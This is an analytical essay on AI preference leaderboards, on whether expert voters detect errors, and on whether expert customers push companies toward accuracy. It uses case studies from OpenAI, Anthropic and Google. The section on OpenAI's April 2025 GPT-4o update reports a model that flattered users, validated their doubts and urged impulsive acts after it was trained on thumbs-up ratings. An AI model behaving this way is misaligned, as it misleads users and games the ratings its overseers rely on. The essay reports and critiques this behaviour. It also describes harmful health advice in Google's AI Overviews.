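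The best-known preference leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then clicks one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena has collected more than 5 million votes, and AI companies often cite its ranking.

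Models face different opponents, so simply counting wins would favour those that met weak ones. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the Bradley-Terry model to deal with this. It gives every model a score, ξ, and the probability that model m beats model n depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₙ − ξₘ))

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of votes, and B beats C in 60%. A's score is then 1.10 above B's, and B's is 0.41 above C's. That puts A about 1.50 above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C in 82% of votes, even if nobody has compared them. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to look like chess ratings, which would put A 191 points ahead of B and 261 ahead of C.

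The formula doesn't include correctness, so a vote reflects it only if the voter notices an error and lets it outweigh everything else. Suppose one of two answers is wrong, and 40% of voters notice the error and reject that answer. If the other voters choose at random, the correct answer gets 70% of the votes. But if the wrong answer is better written and 80% of the other voters prefer it, the correct answer gets only 52%. If only 30% of voters notice the error, the correct answer gets 44% and loses.

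### Chatbot Arena's crowd and its "experts"

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of visitors' votes in a comparison that is now mainly of historical interest. They took 160 votes on GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and 160 on GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two "experts," both graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

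| Who is compared | Agreement, Llama-2-13B votes | Kappa (estimated) | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo votes | Kappa (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | −0.07 | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 0.18 | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 0.51 | 79.4% | 0.16 |

Chiang and colleagues consider these agreement rates high. They say the experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often than with visitors, mostly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap averages about 8 points, but almost all of it comes from the votes on Llama-2-13B. On the GPT-3.5-Turbo votes, visitors agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

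Much of the raw agreement also arises because both groups usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Visitors chose it in 76% to 81% of comparisons and the experts in 83% to 89%, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 67% to 79%. The estimated kappas, which assume that ties were rare, suggest that visitors and the first expert agreed on the Llama-2-13B votes no more often than they would by chance.

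The paper doesn't say that the students had any training in the subjects of the questions, which range from poetry to medicine on Chatbot Arena. The comparison therefore shows more about care and fact-checking than about expertise. The same research group used "expert" just as loosely for an earlier test, *MT-Bench*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls the test's 58 raters "expert-level" because most were graduate students.

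### Leaderboards with qualified voters

Newer leaderboards try to collect votes from people who know the subject. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for clinicians, and *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for researchers. Arena has separate rankings for expert questions and for particular occupations. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert ranking with the general one.

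| | MedArena | SciArena | Arena's expert and occupational rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on voters | An account with Doximity, a network for medical professionals, or a US provider number; credentials from other countries go unverified | 102 researchers with at least two peer-reviewed papers each; other voters only have to pass a check for abnormal voting | None described |
| Votes | 1,571, from 357 clinicians | 20,832 | Not stated |
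| Voters' reasons | Given for 153 votes | Optional, with no tally in the main text | None reported |
| Comparison with a general ranking | Not reported | Not reported | Large differences for some models |
| Comparison with an accuracy test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In MedArena, about a third of the reasons clinicians gave for their votes concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The paper's abstract puts clarity ahead of accuracy, but its results put accuracy second. Most votes came without a reason, so only about 30 of the 1,571 came with one about accuracy. Some of these reasons show expertise. For example, one voter judging answers about a microscope image wrote that both were wrong and that one had mistaken brain tissue for liver. Errors may have influenced a larger share of votes, since a complaint about a reference "which does not exist"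 was counted as a reason about references rather than accuracy.

Clinicians probably didn't read many of the answers in full. They took a median of 55 seconds to compare two answers that together typically ran to about 8,000 characters, which would take roughly five minutes to read, though some may have read part of the text while it was still appearing on the screen. Bold text made an answer more likely to win and lists made it less likely, while length made no significant difference after adjustment for other features. Adjusting for all these features hardly changed the models' ranking, but the features don't measure how clearly an answer explains something.

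Wu and colleagues don't compare their ranking with an accuracy test, but one result suggests that the ranking could differ from one based on accuracy. GPT-4o scored 122 points more than o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering and generally did better on tests with known answers. On the usual scale, that gap means clinicians would prefer GPT-4o in about two-thirds of direct comparisons. Most of the gap remained after the adjustment for style. GPT-4o may have given more useful answers to clinicians' everyday requests, many of them for things like patient messages and note templates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too many votes.

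In **SciArena**, researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote between answers that two models write from the same retrieved papers. The votes are fairly consistent. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same answers, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for GDPval's graders. Researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their verdict 94% of the time.

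The best evidence that these voters notice errors comes from citations. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model, o4-mini, check whether each citation supported the answer. Supporting citations made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.155 in the Bradley-Terry model), while irrelevant or contradicting ones made it less likely (−0.154). On Search Arena, a similar site for general users, both kinds made an answer more likely to win, by almost the same amount (0.29 and 0.27). This suggests that researchers consider whether a citation supports the answer, while general users reward citations whether or not they do.

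SciArena and Chatbot Arena also differ in their questions and answers, so expertise may not explain the whole contrast. Length had less influence on SciArena than on Chatbot Arena, but this may be partly because SciArena removes most formatting and puts all answers in a similar style. A citation can also support a false claim if the cited paper is wrong.

Three of the SciArena researchers reviewed 150 votes from the wider community but couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. They considered 12 of the other 133 votes (9%) wrong, meaning that most reviewers would probably disagree with those votes. This check compares votes with other people's likely preferences, so a vote for a convincing false answer could pass it.

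Arena's expert ranking uses only the hardest questions from "expert users", but LMArena doesn't explain how it identifies these people. Arena's help page describes the occupational rankings as filters for questions associated with a profession, so a question about drug doses could count as medical whether a doctor or a parent asked it. Scale Labs identifies users' professions from their résumés on Showdown, its own comparison site. This is better evidence of who is voting, although a job title doesn't guarantee knowledge of the particular question.

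The expert ranking differs from the general one. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points in the general ranking and Grok 4.1 had 1465, so voters would choose each about half the time. On expert questions, Opus had 1545 and Grok had 1440, so voters would choose Opus about 65% of the time. These figures include an adjustment for style.

But the questions changed along with the voters. Opus may be better at hard questions, in which case laypeople might also have preferred its answers to them. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert questions, while other models lost 9. This could mean that correctness matters more on hard questions, but Opus gained more without reasoning than with it. To isolate the effect of expertise, Arena would need to show the same pairs of answers to experts and laypeople.

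### The reasons experts give

An older study, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), looked more closely at why experts prefer one long answer to another. The researchers hired 13 experts in seven fields through the freelancing site Upwork, each with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The experts judged 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and writing a paragraph to justify their choice.

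When one answer came from GPT-3 and the other from a person, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 62% of the time on average. Their preferences varied widely by field. The historians chose GPT-3's answer only 24% of the time, while the one law expert chose it for nine of ten questions.

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' justifications with 50 by crowdworkers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs, and crowdworkers in 20. Experts gave completeness as the deciding factor in 12 justifications and crowdworkers in 6, while crowdworkers more often decided based on conciseness or specific details. But both groups cited ease of understanding most often as the deciding factor, and did so at the same rate.

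Experts and crowdworkers judged different questions. Experts also had to explain their choices, while crowdworkers could skip the explanation. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention factual accuracy. The difference in how often the groups mentioned accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Their shared preference for clear answers is harder to explain this way.

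Some of the experts' reasons show knowledge that laypeople lack. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots partly because it said blood thinners break clots down, which is false. But another preferred GPT-3's explanation of why people go bald on the top of the head because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes. The environmental cause was that the sides and back get less sun. Sunlight isn't an established explanation for this pattern, and the expert also wrote that most baldness is genetic. The expert may therefore have counted a false claim in the answer's favor.

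### Shared tastes or two correct answers?

Experts may choose answers for their detail and presentation, much as laypeople do, even when those answers are wrong. Or both answers may now often be correct, in which case it is reasonable to choose the clearer one. Votes and stated reasons can't show which explanation is right, because a voter could describe either the better of two correct answers or a convincing wrong answer as "more detailed".

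The second explanation is weak for the older studies, because GPT-3 made many errors, as did the version of ChatGPT that Kabir and colleagues tested on programming questions. It is more plausible when current models answer routine questions. On questions at the edge of a field, one of the answers will still often be wrong, since even GPT-6 Astra failed three of First Proof's ten problems in October 2026.

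Disagreement among experts also gives some support to the idea that many answers are close in quality. In Hwang and colleagues' study of scientific reports, agreement among raters rose from 55% to 82.9% when cases where one rater called a tie and the other had a preference no longer counted as disagreement. (According to the paper, these cases received half credit, but that could raise the figure to 77.5% at most.) The experts therefore seem to have picked opposite winners only about 17% of the time. They agreed more when the systems differed more in quality. They also valued different things, with one favouring relevant, thorough reports and another giving more weight to well-supported claims.

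Even if experts catch every error, their votes can rank a less accurate model first. In this invented example, a plain model is right 95% of the time and a polished one 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When correctness doesn't decide the vote, 60% of experts prefer the polished answer.

| Which answers are correct | Share of comparisons | Votes for the plain model if experts catch every error | Votes for the plain model if they catch none |
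|---|---|---|---|
| Only the plain model's | 14.25% | 100% | 40% |
| Only the polished model's | 4.25% | 0% | 40% |
| Both or neither | 81.5% | 40% | 40% |
| All comparisons | 100% | 47% | 40% |

The polished model wins whether or not voters notice errors, even though it gives three times as many wrong answers as the plain model. Perfect error detection raises the plain model's share of the vote by only 7 points, so it is hard to tell from the final ranking whether voters noticed errors.

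To find out, researchers would need to know which answers were correct. Specialists who haven't seen the votes could check both answers in each pair, or the researchers could use questions with known answers. They could then look at how experts voted on pairs with exactly one correct answer. If experts chose it nearly every time, style mostly affects their votes when both answers are equally correct. If they chose it about as often as laypeople who voted on the same pairs, the two groups are probably rewarding the same things.

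After voting, each person should say whether either answer contains an error. This would separate experts who missed an error from those who saw it and preferred the answer anyway. Another group could judge the same answers rewritten in one plain style. If the correct answer then won more often, its original presentation had lost it votes.

Such a study would need many comparisons, because only pairs with exactly one correct answer are useful. In the invented example, 18.5% of pairs meet that condition, so specialists would need to check about 2,700 pairs to find 500 useful ones. At that rate, all of MedArena's votes would include about 290 useful pairs. SciArena has published more than 20,000 votes, so specialists could start checking those answers now.

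## Do expert users make commercial models more accurate?

Expert users could make a commercial model more accurate for everyone, but there is little direct evidence that they do. To do so, they would have to be a fairly large share of the customers, and laypeople would have to use the same model and want the same things from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each changed something recently after people noticed problems in their AI products, but none reported making a model more accurate because expert customers were leaving.

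### The market argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Experts notice errors that laypeople miss.
2. They complain to the company or switch to a more accurate rival.
3. The company sees this and works out that errors are the reason.
4. It improves accuracy, because this costs less than losing those customers.
5. Laypeople receive the same improved model, although they never noticed the errors.

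Laypeople need this protection because many AI answers are what economists call credence goods, whose quality a buyer can't judge even after using them. For example, a car owner who pays a mechanic for a new part may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, contrasts such goods with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

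Whether and when someone discovers an error in an AI answer depends partly on their expertise. If an answer describes Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, a patient may never find out that this is wrong, whereas a pharmacologist already knows. A programmer who runs a faulty function often discovers the mistake soon afterwards. Expertise can therefore enable customers to tell a more accurate product from a less accurate one.

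The idea that informed buyers protect everyone else comes from work on prices. In *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977), Salop and Stiglitz imagined a market in which some shoppers know every shop's price and the rest know none. The informed shoppers always go to a cheap shop, while the others choose at random, as Varian (1980) explains in *A Model of Sales*. If enough shoppers are informed, an expensive shop loses too much business, so prices fall for everyone.

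A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how many experts this might take for AI. The company earns a margin of m dollars a month from each customer, and making its AI more accurate costs c dollars per customer. A share s of the customers are experts. Each expert detects poor accuracy with probability d, and those who detect it leave for a more accurate rival. Laypeople never detect it.

If the company doesn't improve the model, it loses an average of s × d × m per customer. Improvement costs c per customer, so it pays if

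s × d > c/m

With m = $20, c = $3 and d = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.15, so experts must make up more than 0.15/0.6 = 25% of customers.

| Experts among 1,000 customers | Experts who leave if accuracy stays poor | Margin lost | Cost of improving the model for everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | $1,200 | $3,000 | Improvement loses money |
| 250 | 150 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Break-even |
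| 400 | 240 | $4,800 | $3,000 | Improvement pays |

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Experts may miss most errors at work, as the physicians who edited faulty drafts did. If d, an expert's chance of detecting poor accuracy and leaving, were one in three, experts would have to be more than 45% of customers. But laypeople notice some errors too. If d is 0.6 and each layperson has a 10% chance of detecting poor accuracy and leaving, the threshold falls from 25% to 10%.

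The cost per customer also depends on how the company improves the model. Letting a model work longer on each answer costs money every time someone asks a question, while hiring experts to grade training answers costs the same however many people use the model. If a company with 20 million customers spends $6 million a month on expert grading, it spends 30 cents per customer, and the grading pays for itself if at least 2.5% of customers are experts. So large companies may have a reason to make some improvements even if few of their customers are experts.

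The hardest number to estimate is d, because noticing an error is easier than noticing that a product is less accurate than its rivals. Suppose one product gets 10% of questions wrong and its rival gets 5% wrong. An expert who asks each product 50 questions and catches 60% of errors will find, on average, 3 errors in the worse product and 1.5 in the better one. But if errors are independent, the expert has only about a 68% chance of finding more errors in the worse product. There is about a 16% chance of finding the same number in both, and a 16% chance of finding more in the better one. Shoppers in Salop and Stiglitz's market had an easier task, since anyone who knows two prices can see which is lower.

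### When laypeople don't benefit

The model assumes that everyone uses the same product and values accuracy. Schwartz and Wilde's *Intervening in Markets* (1979) makes similar assumptions in extending the argument from prices to the small print in contracts. In their model, sellers offer good terms to everyone when all buyers want the same quality and sellers can't tell which buyers read the contract. These conditions may not hold for an AI company.

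A company can also sell experts a separate product. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers are experts and the other numbers stay the same. Improving the model for everyone costs $3,000 and saves $3,600 in lost margin, a gain of $600. Improving it only for the experts costs $900 and saves the same $3,600, a gain of $2,700. The company therefore makes more money by leaving laypeople with the less accurate model. In this example, a separate product pays even if there are very few experts, because the improvement costs $3 per expert and saves an average of $12 in margin.

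Separate products for experts don't always harm laypeople. A company may develop a method for its legal or medical product and later add it to its general model if the method is cheap to run. Laypeople then benefit because the improvement is cheap to share, not because experts threatened to leave the general product.

The argument can also fail if some laypeople prefer something other than accuracy. Suppose the same company improves its model for everyone, and the new model contradicts people more often or admits more uncertainty. If the company keeps all 1,000 customers, it earns $17 from each, or $17,000. Without the improvement, 180 experts (60% of them) leave, and the company earns $16,400 from the remaining customers. If 36 of the 700 laypeople (about 5%) leave because they dislike the new answers, the company earns slightly less than it would have without the improvement.

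### Do informed buyers protect everyone else?

Evidence from software licences suggests that informed buyers can be far too rare to put pressure on sellers. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part.

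In an earlier version covering 66 companies, Bakos and colleagues (2009) also estimated how many informed buyers the market would need. They used the price of maintenance and support to estimate that better licence terms would cost a seller about 20% of the product's price. If every informed buyer refused a product with bad terms, at least 20% of buyers would have to be informed for better terms to be profitable. This is the same calculation as in the AI model, with d = 1 and c/m = 0.2. The observed share of informed buyers was about 0.1%, or 1/200 of the required share.

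The comparison with software licences may understate how often expert users notice AI errors. Shoppers have to make a separate effort to read a licence, while experts come across errors as they use a chatbot. A doctor who asks about drugs every day will probably notice some bad answers without planning to test the product. Bakos and colleagues also point out that a lack of informed buyers doesn't prove that licence terms are bad, because companies may protect their reputations. But their study shows that easy access to information isn't enough. Shoppers could open the licences with one click, and the researchers concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding them. Checking AI answers may present a similar obstacle, since it can take much longer than reading them.

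Experts buy differently when they know a product well. In 2013, Bayer aspirin cost more than three times as much as the store brand at CVS, an American pharmacy chain, although both had the same dose and active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) combined American households' purchase records with a survey of what shoppers knew. Pharmacists chose the store brand for 91% of their headache remedies, compared with 74% for the average household. The difference between experts and others remained after the researchers accounted for income, other personal characteristics, and where and when people shopped.

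Informed shoppers have not eliminated the extra cost of national brands, which received 60% of the money spent on aspirin in data studied by Bronnenberg and colleagues. A pharmacy can stock both a national brand and a cheaper equivalent, so pharmacists who buy the cheaper one don't protect laypeople from overpaying. The researchers estimate that if every shopper were as well informed as a pharmacist or physician, and prices stayed the same, national brands of headache remedies would lose half of their variable profits. The comparison with chatbots is limited because people who buy Bayer overpay for a sound product, whereas people who use a poor chatbot may act on false advice.

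The study also shows that expertise is narrow. Registered nurses could name 85% of the active ingredients in the survey and knew far more about them than lawyers did, although the lawyers had more schooling. But chefs were more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, while health workers were not.

A general chatbot answers questions on almost every subject, so the same customer may be an expert on one question and a layperson on another. A cardiologist might catch a wrong dose of a heart drug but accept a false statement about tenancy law. If few property lawyers use the chatbot, its tenancy advice could stay poor even if a large share of its customers are experts in other fields.

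### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI asks experienced model designers to spend time with each new model and judge how it behaves, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Before the release, some of them said the update felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

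The update did well in most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

User feedback probably also contributed to the problem. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for several things, including whether its answers are correct and whether users like them. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

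Laypeople can outvote experts in such ratings. Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of them experts, rate a convincing but wrong answer. Sixty experts and 90 laypeople give it a thumbs-down, and everyone else approves, so it has 85% approval. A correct but blunt answer that annoys one person in five gets only 80%. A company that trains on these ratings would reward the wrong answer, unless it knows which ratings came from experts or has another way to measure correctness. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so experts in any one field were probably a small share of them.

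OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. In its account, OpenAI doesn't separate experts' complaints from anyone else's.

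The case is better evidence about answers that flatter users than about the effect of expert customers. The testers were employees experienced in designing models, and they could have disliked the flattery without knowing whether the advice was true. Flattery makes an answer inaccurate when it validates a mistaken belief, but an answer that praises a sound plan too warmly may contain no factual error.

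### Complaints about Claude

In the summer of 2025, users found a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse. The first, on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious syntax errors into code. The other could remove the most probable next word from the options a model chose from.

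Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. The server error affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

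By late August, user reports had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic knew complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes in its systems.

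Some of those complaints came from developers. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a Claude Code user, describes "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". In its account, Anthropic refers to "users" without saying how many were programmers. It notes that developers and researchers often find new ways to evaluate its models, and invites them to share these.

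Anthropic fixed the server error and reversed the changes behind the other two bugs. It developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that customers use. It also switched to a more exact but slightly less efficient method for choosing words. These changes protected users who had never complained, including laypeople, so the last step of the market argument was correct in this case.

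Complaints were the main channel in this case. Anthropic doesn't say whether customers left, although the threat of their leaving may have mattered. Willison wrote in *Anthropic*, a comment on the postmortem, that the company's reputation for running its models reliably had "taken a notable hit".

But the complaints only restored Claude's earlier quality. A sudden decline is also easier to notice than a steady error rate, because daily users can compare the tool with how it worked the week before. If Claude had always given the same wrong advice about a drug, there would have been no sudden increase in complaints. Some of the errors also took no expertise to notice, since anyone who reads English could spot a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer.

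### Health errors in Google's AI Overviews

Experts clearly noticed factual errors in the third case, but they acted through a newspaper rather than as customers. In January 2026, the Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported false and misleading health information in the AI Overviews above Google's search results. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, the investigation began after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns.

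One Google AI summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying. Following it could leave a patient less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. A layperson would have little reason to doubt the summary, because it resembles ordinary advice about healthy eating.

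Another summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex. A person with serious liver disease could have concluded that their results were healthy. Each range might be correct for some people, so a layperson who checked it against another website could still miss the problem.

Google removed some summaries after the Guardian presented its findings, according to Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026). But it removed them only for particular search phrases (Android Authority, *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice*, 2026). Slightly different wording could still produce a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

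Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson told the Guardian the company doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. Google may also have improved the underlying system, but its statement includes no details that would make this possible to check.

When a company removes a bad AI summary that experts reported, it helps everyone who would have run the same search, but does little for people whose searches the experts never tested. Legal scholars have described a similar pattern in contracts, where a seller sets harsh terms for everyone but relaxes them for customers who complain. A company that corrects only the errors experts report can satisfy its critics while most of its errors remain.

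| Product | Who noticed | How the company found out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some of OpenAI's own testers, before the release | Informal testing, then usage data and user feedback | OpenAI restored the old version and promised stricter release checks |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Users, some of them developers | Direct feedback and public complaints | Anthropic fixed three bugs and made its evaluations more sensitive |
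| AI Overviews, January 2026 | Health groups, charities and professionals | A newspaper investigation | Google removed the summaries for some searches |

### Paid experts and expert customers

AI companies also pay experts to write rubrics and grade answers. These experts can make a model more accurate without being customers, so an improvement in a model's medical answers doesn't show that doctors who use it caused the change.

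Paid experts solve one problem with the market argument, which is that customers who cancel a subscription may not say why. An expert tells the company which answer is wrong and often what is wrong with it. OpenAI has used experts for similar work in HealthBench, GDPval and its code reviews. A company can also choose questions on which it expects errors, including errors that few customers would notice.

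But a company still has to decide how to weigh these experts' verdicts against users' ratings. Paid experts can help measure correctness, while customers influence how much it costs the company to prefer correct answers over popular ones. A company might pay for accuracy even if its customers couldn't detect it, because it wants good test results or fears lawsuits and bad publicity. Paid experts can also make the same mistakes as each other, and collecting more of their grades won't remove those mistakes.

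Recent results show how hard it is to identify expert users' influence on accuracy. Cruz and Rey-Blanco reported in 2026 that GPT-5.4's answers outscored physicians' own on HealthBench Professional. The model did well by the standards of the physicians who wrote the rubrics, but the result doesn't show whether those physicians' work for OpenAI, other training or feedback from doctors who use ChatGPT explains its higher score.

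Products sold only to professionals are a better test of whether expert customers make models more accurate, because s is close to 100%. In the invented example, improving accuracy would then be profitable if experts had more than a 15% chance of detecting poor accuracy. Yet the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 often hallucinated, even though most of their customers were lawyers, so having expert customers didn't guarantee accuracy.

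Lawyers may still have made the tools more accurate, since the tools might have been even worse with lay customers. They may also have lacked a more accurate tool to switch to. A law firm often chooses a research tool for everyone who works there, so a lawyer who notices errors may have to convince a manager before the vendor loses any money. The same is true of doctors whose hospital buys an AI product.

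Evidence from 2026 also suggests that experts might not choose the most accurate product even if the decision were theirs. Clinicians on MedArena, for example, preferred GPT-4o to o1, which generally did better on accuracy tests. If a doctor keeps using a less accurate model because it writes better patient letters, the company that makes it won't lose a customer over the model's errors.

Developers' complaints about Claude are stronger evidence, because they reported real problems from using the product at work. Programming may be a special case, though, because developers can run code, many discuss AI tools publicly, and some can switch tools without asking anyone. Doctors and lawyers may find all of these harder, partly because their conversations often contain confidential information.

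### Could a study isolate the effect of expert users?

None of the studies and cases above isolates the effect of expert users on accuracy. Each case follows one product after people noticed a problem, without comparing it to a similar product that had only lay users. Bronnenberg and colleagues measured what experts bought, and Bakos and colleagues measured whether shoppers read licences, but neither study tested whether informed buyers made a product better.

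Comparing a model's progress in different subjects wouldn't be enough to show that expert users make it more accurate. A model might improve faster at programming than at tenancy law because many of its customers are programmers. But the reason might also be that companies can test code automatically, which makes it easier to train a model to write code, or that they hired more programmers as graders.

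A company could isolate the effect of feedback by training one copy of a model on expert users' ratings of a set of answers and another copy on lay users' ratings of the same answers. Researchers would ask both copies new questions with known answers. If the copy trained on experts' ratings made fewer errors, the raters' expertise would be the likely cause. A third copy trained on paid experts' ratings would show whether experts judge differently when grading is their job.

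To measure the effect of the threat that experts might leave, which this experiment wouldn't capture, researchers could look for professions that gained access to a product at different times, for example because a national association bought subscriptions for its members. Every month, they would test the model on questions from each profession's field. They would have to use the version laypeople use, because the company might have improved only the one it sold to the association. If accuracy rose faster in a field after its experts joined, and the company had not hired more experts in that field at the same time, the new customers would be a plausible explanation.
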